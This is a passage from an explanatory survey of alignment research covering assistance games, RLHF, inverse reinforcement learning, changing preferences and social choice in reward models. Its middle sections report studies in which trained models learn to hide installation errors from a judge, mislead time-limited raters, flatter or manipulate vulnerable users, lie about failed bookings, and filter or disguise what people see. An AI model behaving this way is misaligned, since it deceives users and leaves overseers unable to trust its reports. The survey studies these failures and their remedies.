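| Make the crust, ask Alice when she arrives, then add the filling | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 |

A reward learner can choose only among the first three plans, so its best result is 7. The assistant gets 9.5 by delaying the question. Delaying helps because the first hour's work is the same whatever Alice answers. If each filling needed its own crust, a robot that started on a guess would have to start again two-thirds of the time. The last plan would then be worth about 10 − 0.5 − 2/3 × 4 = 6.8, and phoning would be slightly better.

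Shah and colleagues concluded that having the two modules take turns, with ten steps of learning, ten steps of acting and so on, doesn't work because the modules still don't communicate. They considered this design because people often suggested it. In the pie example, the acting module wouldn't take the coming question into account, so it would add its best guess at the filling unless its turn happened to end when the crust was ready.

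An assistant can also tell which questions are worth asking. Shah imagines a new household robot that asks when you like to eat dinner, then what colour you would paint your house, then where you would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three answers are informative about θ. A module that only estimates θ has no reason to skip the last question, but an assistant that plans its own actions can postpone it until an invasion looks likely.

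*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a language model to make this kind of choice. The model can ask a question, answer directly or cover several interpretations at once, and it is given the penalty for each option. Rewarding lucky guesses about what an ambiguous request means would teach the model to guess, so the training method looks for the sequence of actions with the highest average reward over the possible interpretations.

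The third advantage is that an assistant can learn from what people would do anyway. Shah's robot is loading the dishwasher when it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. An IRL system could learn from Alice too, but it would watch her bake the whole pie and help the next time. In the numerical example, suppose that half the time Alice comes home carrying the fruit she wants. The robot then has to ask only the other half of the time, and the value of its plan rises to 9.75.

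In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) make the related complaint that people often have to supply rewards or demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what information would help.

### What the judge sees

RLHF rewards responses that a judge would approve of, not the pie or Alice's satisfaction with it. This is harmless as long as judges approve of the right things. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the judge sees only part of what the system did.

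In one example, an agent can skip installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, attempt the installation normally, or attempt it with a command that suppresses error messages. The judge sees only a log. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the command. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the judge can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

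For example, suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 (because it is harder to repair) and skipping the installation 0. Suppose also that the judge sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the installation. The judge then values the empty log at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5.

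| Agent's choice | True average value | Average value to the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skip | 0 | −0.5 |
| Install normally | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |

With RLHF, the agent will learn to hide errors, and more comparisons from the same judge won't help. Hiding errors would stop increasing the agent's reward only if the judge thought an empty log was at least 80% likely to conceal a failure.

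Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where each course of events always produces the same observations. With unlimited data, standard RLHF finds a policy that maximises the judge's average valuation, V, instead of the true average value, G. V − G equals the average amount by which the judge overestimates the agent minus the average amount by which the judge underestimates it. If RLHF's policy does not maximise G and the truly best policy does not maximise V, then RLHF's policy has a higher V and a lower G than the best policy. Its V − G is therefore larger, so on average the judge overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both.

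The paper calls the first possibility deceptive inflation, and the hidden error is an example. It calls the second overjustification, which means giving up real value to make a good impression. For example, a PhD student might spend an entire weekly meeting on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Some of these failures come from how the human is modeled. Standard RLHF assumes that the judge saw everything, but developers could instead model what the judge saw and believed. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated judge in four cases. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the modified version found it in three cases, once by what they consider luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same with or without the error-hiding command, so no comparison could show how the judge valued the two separately. A reward learner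 can therefore avoid some of these failures without becoming an assistant, but its developers need to know what the judge believes about unseen events.

### Learning to win approval

The same thing happens with real judges who are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

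Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked at feedback from users instead of paid raters. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They wrote 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

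| Situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about an error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | A good short-term experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
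| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. A model learning to flatter users who all reward flattery is not very surprising, so in the more important experiment, only 2% of the users in the first situation were vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful desires, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions didn't mention that the vulnerable users were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change from the original model.

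The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training mix, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the first situation, even though it improved the model's test scores. Removing harmful conversations from the training data with another model helped more, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to discourage the user from travelling, which is harder to detect.

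The researchers simulated the users and chose situations where they expected manipulation to be rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often that happens in products. Paid raters are also harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about who will rate it. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general, as happened in Wen's experiment.

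### Does assistance remove the motive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues claim that an assistant in an assistance game has no incentive to deceive the human, because it earns the true reward whether or not the human approves. In the CUDA example, it would earn 1 point for installing normally and 0.5 for hiding errors, so it would leave the errors visible.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines this claim for games in which each player may see only part of the world. Some of its results support the claim. In one game, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, with a 50% chance of success. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human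 doesn't run it and both players score 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a successful install, and the average score is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its failures. More generally, an assistant that observes nothing the human doesn't also observe never needs to hide anything to get the best result, provided that the human follows their part of the best joint strategy.

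This changes when the assistant knows something the human doesn't. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but give the human more information. Suppose a human lists the available versions of CUDA to pick one, and only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with the other software. If the list has four versions and one is compatible, a human who picks at random succeeds 25% of the time. If the assistant secretly deletes the other three from the list, the human always succeeds. When the assistant has no other way to communicate, it hides versions under every optimal pair of policies in this game.

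Calling this hiding information is a bit strange, since the human ends up knowing more. Emmons and colleagues resolve the puzzle by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action. A human who knows that the assistant deletes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this wider sense. They also avoid the word "deception", because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though perhaps less certain ones. But a user who doesn't know the policy will falsely believe that only one version exists, even if that does no harm here.

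The other two reasons for interference come from the human's limitations. In one example, an assistant will later have to choose computers for a human, so it needs to know whether they prefer machines built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs). Only CPU machines are available now, so the human's choice will reveal nothing about this preference. The assistant can disguise one of them as a GPU machine and see which the human picks. An optimal pair of strategies exists without the disguise, but it requires the human to use the choice between two CPU machines as a code for their views on GPUs, which nobody would do. Most people would call the disguise deception, even though the assistant has exactly the human's goals.

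The remaining reason is human error. Suppose a human has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies the better setting but not its value. As in the noisy models from earlier sections, the human chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(value). With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, so the human picks it 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the human picks it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, and gets 3.86 on average. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual, though the gain is tiny and depends entirely on people being more careless when they know little is at stake.

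The assistant takes more control when the human makes larger errors. Emmons and colleagues simulated a human choosing among five products. The human sees one attribute of each product, and the assistant sees another attribute of two of them and can hide products before the human chooses. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for the human. When the human was more rational, hiding too many products wasted what the human knew about them.

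If the human and the assistant can tell each other everything they know, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant hides nothing and the human takes what they see at face value. In the CUDA example, the assistant could say which version works. But communication takes time, and people may not understand what the assistant tells them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice. They suggest that assistants could disclose when they filter what someone sees and let that person turn the filter off.

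Laidlaw's claim therefore holds for one motive, the desire for undeserved approval. An assistant that earns the true reward has no reason to seek such approval, but it may still have reasons to control what people see. A user may not be able to tell which motive the assistant has, since a helpfully shortened list and a suppressed error message both look like missing output.

Training an assistant this way also requires a source for the true reward. In Minecraft and in the simulated conversations, the training set-up already contained the goal. A company that trains on conversations with its customers has ratings and complaints instead, and an assistant that learns from those has the same incentives as the models in Williams's experiment.

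### The case for learning a reward first

A learned reward is a separate object that developers can test before they train anything on it. In the CUDA example, they could score a few logs and find that an empty one gets −0.5 and an honest error message −4. They would then know that the reward favours hiding errors, although they would have to think of the test first. Some assistants allow a similar check. AssistanceZero, for example, has a separate output for its belief about the house. But developers can't tell from an assistant's belief when it will ask, act or hide something, because that depends on the rest of its policy.

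Reward learning also lets developers collect comparisons once and use the resulting reward model to score as many answers as they like. An assistant instead has to train with a user, usually a simulated one, who reacts to what it does. In Suh's experiments, a poor simulator could cancel out the benefit of this training.

Assistance games are also harder to scale. The blog post *human ai collaboration* calls them "extremely intractable to solve" and says that researchers usually work on learning preferences or on coordination, but not both at once. AssistanceZero has since handled both in a large game. In the worst case, though, when both players have private observations, finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every such game in time polynomial in its size. If the players share all their private information, the game becomes a POMDP, which is probably easier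 to solve, but general POMDPs are still intractable for large problems. RLHF avoids these difficulties by not planning around future answers, and developers already use it on very large models.

The two approaches can be combined. Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from what the system does once trained, and told the TalkRL podcast that developers could use human feedback to train a system that behaves like an assistant. For example, raters could prefer a model that starts on a pie's crust and asks about the filling later. But they would need to judge the whole interaction, and they could still reward a model for hiding its mistakes.

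Both approaches need a model of how people behave. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) points out that earlier work on assistance could account for people's biases only if designers knew them in advance, and proposes an assistant that infers the biases along with the reward. The table compares the main methods for learning from one person.

| Method | What it assumes | What it asks of people | What it guarantees |
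| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRL | The person acts almost optimally, as if alone | Demonstrations | A reward that fits the behaviour, though rarely the only one |
| Standard RLHF | The judge sees everything relevant, and inconsistent choices are noise | Comparisons of responses | With unlimited data, correct values up to an added constant |
| RLHF that models what the judge sees | Developers know what the judge believes about unseen events | Comparisons of responses | The same, but only if the feedback leaves no ambiguity |
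| Assistance with a fixed human model | The human model is correct | To behave as the model predicts | The highest average reward possible with that human, if the POMDP can be solved |
| Assistance with an optimal pair of policies | Both players follow the same convention | To teach, and to know how the assistant interprets them | The highest average reward any pair can earn |
| Repeated assistance, as in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | The assistant sees the reward after each round | To follow a learning algorithm over many rounds | In the long run, at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair would earn |

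## What if the model of the person is wrong, or the person has no fixed goal?

Every method for learning from one person depends on a model of how that person behaves. The usual model assumes that people do roughly what is best for them, with some random error. But many mistakes aren't random, because people forget things, hold false beliefs and repeat the same errors of judgement. Ideally, an assistant would learn about these failings from people's behaviour while it learns what they want.

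*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's goals and how they act on them. The paper describes a person as a reward function R, which represents their goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into actions and includes all their skills and biases. The assistant can observe only the resulting policy, p(R).

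Suppose someone picks tea over coffee on 88% of mornings. If they choose each drink with probability proportional to exp(β × value), they could value tea one point more than coffee and usually pick the better drink (β = 2), or value tea one point less and usually pick the worse drink (β = −2). Or they may not care and may drink tea out of habit. In general, reversing both the reward and the planner that turns it into choices leaves the policy unchanged. Someone who pursues a goal perfectly therefore behaves like someone who has the opposite goal and always does the worst possible thing for it. The two explanations predict the same choices in every situation, so further observation can't separate them.

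### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Reversing an explanation takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original.

Some wrong explanations of a person's behaviour are probably simpler than the right one. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy that produces this behaviour. Another is that the person always wants to do exactly what they are doing. A program for either needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to contain in some form.

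A sensible explanation also has to identify which actions were mistakes, which takes a lot of extra information. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's values would have to include how much each such bias distorted each choice, and why this one seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It is a conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, but the reversed explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

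To choose between the explanations, the assistant needs assumptions about what counts as approximately rational or which goals are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In the tea example, it would be enough to assume that people follow their tastes and pick what they like more often than what they dislike. Psychologists who pay participants similarly assume that the participants want the money. People must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when a friend has made a mistake. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

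*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people use their limited time and attention well, which researchers call resource rationality. This would rule out the reversed explanation, since nobody who used their time well would reliably choose the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this assumption is enough. Working out which biases are efficient seems extremely difficult, and they argue that the approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

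### Small errors with large effects

An assumption can rule out absurd explanations and still be slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which errors IRL can tolerate in its model of the person. One test is whether the learned reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Its sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), also measures how far apart two rankings are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite).

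Getting β wrong is harmless by this test. The noisy model depends only on β multiplied by value, so an algorithm that assumes β = 1 when it is actually 2 will infer rewards twice as large as the true ones. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies.

Getting the discount factor wrong is not harmless, however small the error. Skalse and Abate prove that it rules out any guarantee that the learned reward will be within 0.5 of the true one. To see why, consider a reward function that includes these extra terms:

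- 990 points for arriving home
- −10 points for each further step spent there
- −1,000 points for leaving

With a discount factor of 0.99, going home and staying there forever earns 990 − 10 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 990 − 990 = 0 extra points. Going home and leaving again also earns 0. The extra terms therefore never affect what a person with this discount factor does, so an algorithm that assumes 0.99 can't infer whether the person's reward function contains them.

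Now suppose the person's discount factor is really 0.98. The later deductions count for less, and going home to stay earns 990 − 10 × 49 = 500 extra points. An assistant that had learned these terms and planned with the correct discount factor would try to send the person home for no good reason. Multiplying the terms by a thousand would raise the false bonus to 500,000 points, but they would still be undetectable with a discount factor of 0.99.

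Errors about the environment cause similar problems. Suppose an algorithm assumes that a bus is on time for 90% of trips. Then it can't distinguish a passenger who doesn't care about punctuality from one who gains 10 points when the bus is on time and loses 90 when it is late, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. If the bus is really on time for 91% of trips, the second passenger gains one point per trip on average. Again, the hidden rewards could be arbitrarily large.

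These are worst cases. A sensible algorithm wouldn't normally choose such odd rewards, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding them in advance might restore some guarantees, provided the true reward function isn't excluded too. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments in which a wrong human model led to large errors that shrank as the model improved. So better psychological models probably help in practice, even though they can't provide a guarantee.

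There may be no discount factor that exactly fits a person's choices. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but would rather have £110 in 31 days than £100 in 30. A fixed discount factor can't produce both choices, because it lowers the value of a reward by the same proportion for each day of delay.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Assistance games usually assume that the human knows θ from the start, but people often have to try things to find out whether they like them. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study an assistant for such a person in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a standard model of learning by trial and error. Each option, or arm, gives a random reward, and the player has to find the best arm.

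In each round of the assistive version, the human suggests an arm and the assistant decides which one to pull. Only the human sees the payout, so the assistant has to learn the human's preferences from suggestions made while the human is still learning what they prefer.

Suppose a person tries a new café that is usually better than their regular one, but it has a bad day, so they go back to the old one. An assistant that treats people's choices as evidence of settled tastes will keep booking the old café, and the person will never find out that the new one is better. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant that always picks the most frequently suggested option can settle permanently on a worse one in this way. A better assistant occasionally tries each option for the person, but less often as time goes on. If the person most often suggests whatever has worked best so far, such an assistant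 will eventually choose the best option almost all the time.

The researchers trained assistants for five simulated learners, using games with four arms and 50 rounds. Each pull gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much the assistant changed the total reward when it had the correct model of the learner, and when it instead assumed that the learner already knew the best arm and made occasional random errors.

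| Simulated learner | Correct model | Assumes a noisily optimal human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm with the probability that it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that are promising or uncertain, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
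| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the correct model, the assistant helped every learner that had much room for improvement. It slightly hurt the near-optimal learner because its training was imperfect, a loss it could have avoided by following that learner's every suggestion. Assuming a noisily optimal human was worse than giving no help in four of the five cases. The exception was a strategy that researchers use to model how real people play bandit games, so the common assumption may do less damage with people than the other four results suggest.

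The learner that switches arms after every loss plays badly alone because it keeps leaving good arms. But the assistant can infer exactly from the learner's next suggestion whether the last pull produced a reward, so it can work out for itself which arms are best. As with the pedagogic humans in the cooking games, the person whose actions are most informative is the easiest to help, though that person may not be the most skilful.

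Lawrence Chan's later blog post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, stands by the main finding that an assistant can prevent people from discovering what they want if it ignores that they are still learning. But Chan worries that the setting was too simple to be interesting, and says data from real people would have made the paper much stronger. The paper also left open how to build the idea into practical algorithms, because it used general-purpose training to find the assistant's policy.

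### Which self should the assistant serve?

The bandit player doesn't know their own tastes yet, but those tastes are fixed. People's tastes change, sometimes because of the system that is trying to satisfy them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting θ change during the game. The transition rule gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ, so the assistant's actions can alter what the person wants.

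In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them, and being shown one is worth −100 to him. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth +100. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0 and the system acts five times.

| Whose preferences count | Always show conspiracy theories | Never show them |
| --- | --- | --- |
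| Bob's at the start | 5 × (−100) = −500 | 0 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 4 × 100 = +300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 5 × 100 = +500 | 0 |

The assistant could have every number in this table and still be unable to work out what to do. Most people would side with Bob as he was at the start. But the same numbers could describe someone who dreads exercise, takes up running at an assistant's urging and comes to love it. In that case, many people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right objective.

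They connect these objectives to existing systems. A recommender system trained on clicks optimises for what the user wants at each moment. RLHF is closer to optimising for what the person wants at the end, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. A reward model fitted once and then optimised reflects what the person wanted at the start, which can stop people from changing their minds. For example, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one.

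Serving a person's initial self can still change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he was.

Making the system short-sighted helps only in some cases. In Bob's case, the first −100 outweighs any gain within a single step, so a system that looked one step ahead and acted on what Bob wanted at each moment would leave him alone. But the same system would show people clickbait, which pleases them at first and later loses their trust. A system that planned further ahead would avoid it.

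Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious objective lets the assistant act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if the assistant had done nothing. This protects Bob, but it would also forbid encouraging the reluctant runner. Their examples are small and assume that the assistant knows exactly how people will change, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which version of a person should count.

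### Values without a common scale

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) turns this into an objection to assistance games, which is that the assistant may be unsure which utility function a person has, but it can't represent the possibility that the person has none.

Suppose someone is choosing between a job near their ageing parents and a job abroad for a cause they believe in, and can't say that either is better. The employer abroad then offers £500 more. Many people still couldn't say which job is better. Giving each job a single score can't represent this. If the scores had been equal, the extra money would make the job abroad better, and if they had been unequal, one job would already have been better.

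The person may have a ranking and just not have worked it out. An assistance game could handle that with a belief over θ. But Berlin, as Spizzirri interprets him, claims that some conflicts have no correct weighting. It is hard to tell the two possibilities apart from the person's choices, since the person has to take one job or the other in either case.

Spizzirri also objects that behaviour is not a norm. Someone who picks one answer over another might be expressing a deep commitment, following the crowd or misunderstanding the question, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point when they compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be. Spizzirri goes further, arguing that even a perfect record of what people want wouldn't show that an AI system ought to pursue it, and that assuming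 a utility function deserves to be maximised is already a moral judgement.

One response is to let preferences be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each option several scores, or a range, so that some pairs have no ranking. The traditional worry is that others could exploit such an agent. An assistant acting for the job seeker might swap the better-paid job abroad for the one near the parents, then swap that for the same job abroad without the extra £500. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a rational agent must have a utility function.

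Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, since the assistant must eventually weigh the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Asking seems right for a choice of career, which should be the person's decision anyway. It doesn't work for a content moderation system that makes thousands of decisions an hour about free expression and safety.

Another response is to stop treating preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. In one of Carroll's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later orders fast food. A standard for good assistants could specify when an earlier instruction overrides a later one, without first determining which instruction reflects Alice's true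 preferences. But the standards for a role can also conflict, and Spizzirri points out that telling a model to be both helpful and harmless doesn't resolve the conflict between them. People who want different things may also find it hard to agree on standards.

The third response keeps utility functions but limits where they apply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For example, people pay extra for faster delivery, and a reward function can describe that choice well even if it couldn't describe all their choices. A reward function also suits the Minecraft house, because every block was either right or wrong. Spizzirri also accepts fixed objectives for limited tools that people monitor, and objects mainly to using them in highly autonomous systems.

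For those systems, Spizzirri would prefer values that keep developing through interaction with people, but admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable. Carroll's problem would also apply, because the same interaction could change the people.

### From the right game to a trained system

Even if researchers had the right human model and the right set of possible goals, they would still have to build a system that plays the game. Rohin Shah has called assistance games "math poetry about what we want", meaning that they describe a desirable system but not how to build one.

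This would matter less if developers wrote AI systems as explicit planning programs, because they could then give the program a belief over θ and have it choose actions accordingly. Instead, they train neural networks by adjusting them until they score well, which Shah describes as a search over programs. Training scores only what a program does on the training examples, and many programs could do the same things there. Some would keep track of what people might want and try to find out more. Others would have learned habits that look the same in training, such as asking a question whenever a request is short.

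The developers now have Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in reverse. They have to infer what the model is pursuing from its behaviour, and several answers fit. Unlike an assistant watching a person, they can run the model on any input and examine its internal workings. But even a model that asks sensible questions in every test might stop doing so in a situation the tests didn't cover.

Replacing RLHF with assistance games, as Laidlaw and colleagues propose for language models, wouldn't close this gap, because the model might still not learn to maintain a belief about people's goals. Unlike AssistanceZero, an ordinary language model has no separate output where researchers could check for such a belief. The experiments with conversational assistants measured the assistants' questions and results, and a model could do well on both without representing any uncertainty about what the user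 wants.

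## Whose preferences does a trained model follow when people disagree?

Even an assistant that understood each person perfectly would have to decide what to do when people want different things. Developers of language models face this problem constantly, because they pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward model to them. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a shared score. Fitting it produces a single ranking even if people really do want different things, so it works as a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it. We assume for now that everyone answers honestly, although Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can have reasons not to.

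Suppose 70% of people gain 1 point from answer A over answer B, and the other 30% lose 10. On average, A is worse by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 points. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, someone in the majority picks A 73% of the time, and someone in the minority picks it about once in 22,000 comparisons. A therefore wins 0.7 × 73% = 51% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it about 0.05 points higher than B.

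The last step of RLHF can magnify this lead. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained model will give A 51% of the time with a penalty of β = 1, but 99% of the time with β = 0.01.

The minority's choices didn't show how strong their preference was. Someone who would lose 10 points picks B almost every time, and someone who would lose 1,000 can hardly pick it more often. For small differences, the Bradley-Terry curve is nearly a straight line, so strength does affect the result. If all the gains and losses were a tenth as large, A would win only 45% of comparisons, and the reward model would correctly favour B.

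More comparisons of the same kind don't help because, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, populations with very different average utilities can produce the same win rates. For example, if everyone preferred A by 0.05 points, A would also win 51% of comparisons. Asking each person twice would separate the two cases. If people's errors are independent, half the people in the uniform population would contradict themselves, but only 28% would in the divided one. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

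### Reward fitting as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that standard preference learning implicitly combines people's preferences using a voting rule called Borda count. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is answering. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little reading but can leave poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

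The Borda count of an answer is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer chosen at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, provided that there are unlimited comparisons of random pairs and each answer can have any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

1. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count.
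2. Against the same set of rivals, an answer's predicted win rate rises with its score.
3. The answer with the higher Borda count must therefore have the higher score.

Suppose five people compare a short answer, a detailed answer and a padded version of the detailed one. Three of them rank the answers, from best to worst, as short, detailed, padded. The other two rank them detailed, padded, short. Each person always chooses the answer they ranked higher.

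| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against detailed | Wins against padded | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Suppose people rank a short answer, a detailed one and a padded one, and most put the short answer first. A reward model trained on these rankings could still score the detailed answer highest, even if the short one would have won had the developers left out the padded answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

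This isn't always a defect, because Borda count tends to favour compromises like the detailed answer, which is nobody's last choice, over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. Critics reply that Borda count rewards bland answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooled learning ranks answers by average utility if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Problems arise when some answers are much more divisive than others.

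### Learning a distribution over scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the reward model predicts an average μ and a spread σ for each answer, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Divisive answers should get a large spread. Another version divides the scale into levels and predicts a probability for each.

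The researchers tested an ordinary reward model and the version with levels on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. The test included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The ordinary model scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of these prompts. The version with levels did so on 13.4% when the researchers scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, but on 32.1% when they scored answers in the usual way, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

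The distribution can show developers that people disagree about an answer, but developers can't fully recover from it how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average utility using only anonymous comparisons. Developers must also choose how to use the distribution. Using the 1st percentile is sensible for jailbreaks, but elsewhere it could let a few people who dislike an answer block it for everyone.

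### Arrow's theorem

It would be natural to look for a voting rule without these flaws. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some of them are unavoidable. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list his conditions for a rule that combines people's rankings:

- **Any rankings:** the rule works whatever rankings people submit.
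- **Consistency:** the result is a complete ranking, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, so does the result.
- **Independence:** the order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- **No dictator:** no single person's preferences always prevail.

When there are at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. The conflict comes mostly from independence, which requires the rule to rank each pair of options separately. Majority votes on separate pairs can contradict each other. When they do, any consistent ranking must overrule one of the majorities, and choosing which one requires looking at the other pairs.

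| Method | What it gives up |
| --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry fitting with a free score for each answer | Independence, as the padded answer showed |
| Taking a majority vote on each pair, then fitting scores | Independence |
| Taking a majority vote on each pair and stopping there | Consistency |
| Fitting a reward model with limited flexibility | Independence, and sometimes unanimity |
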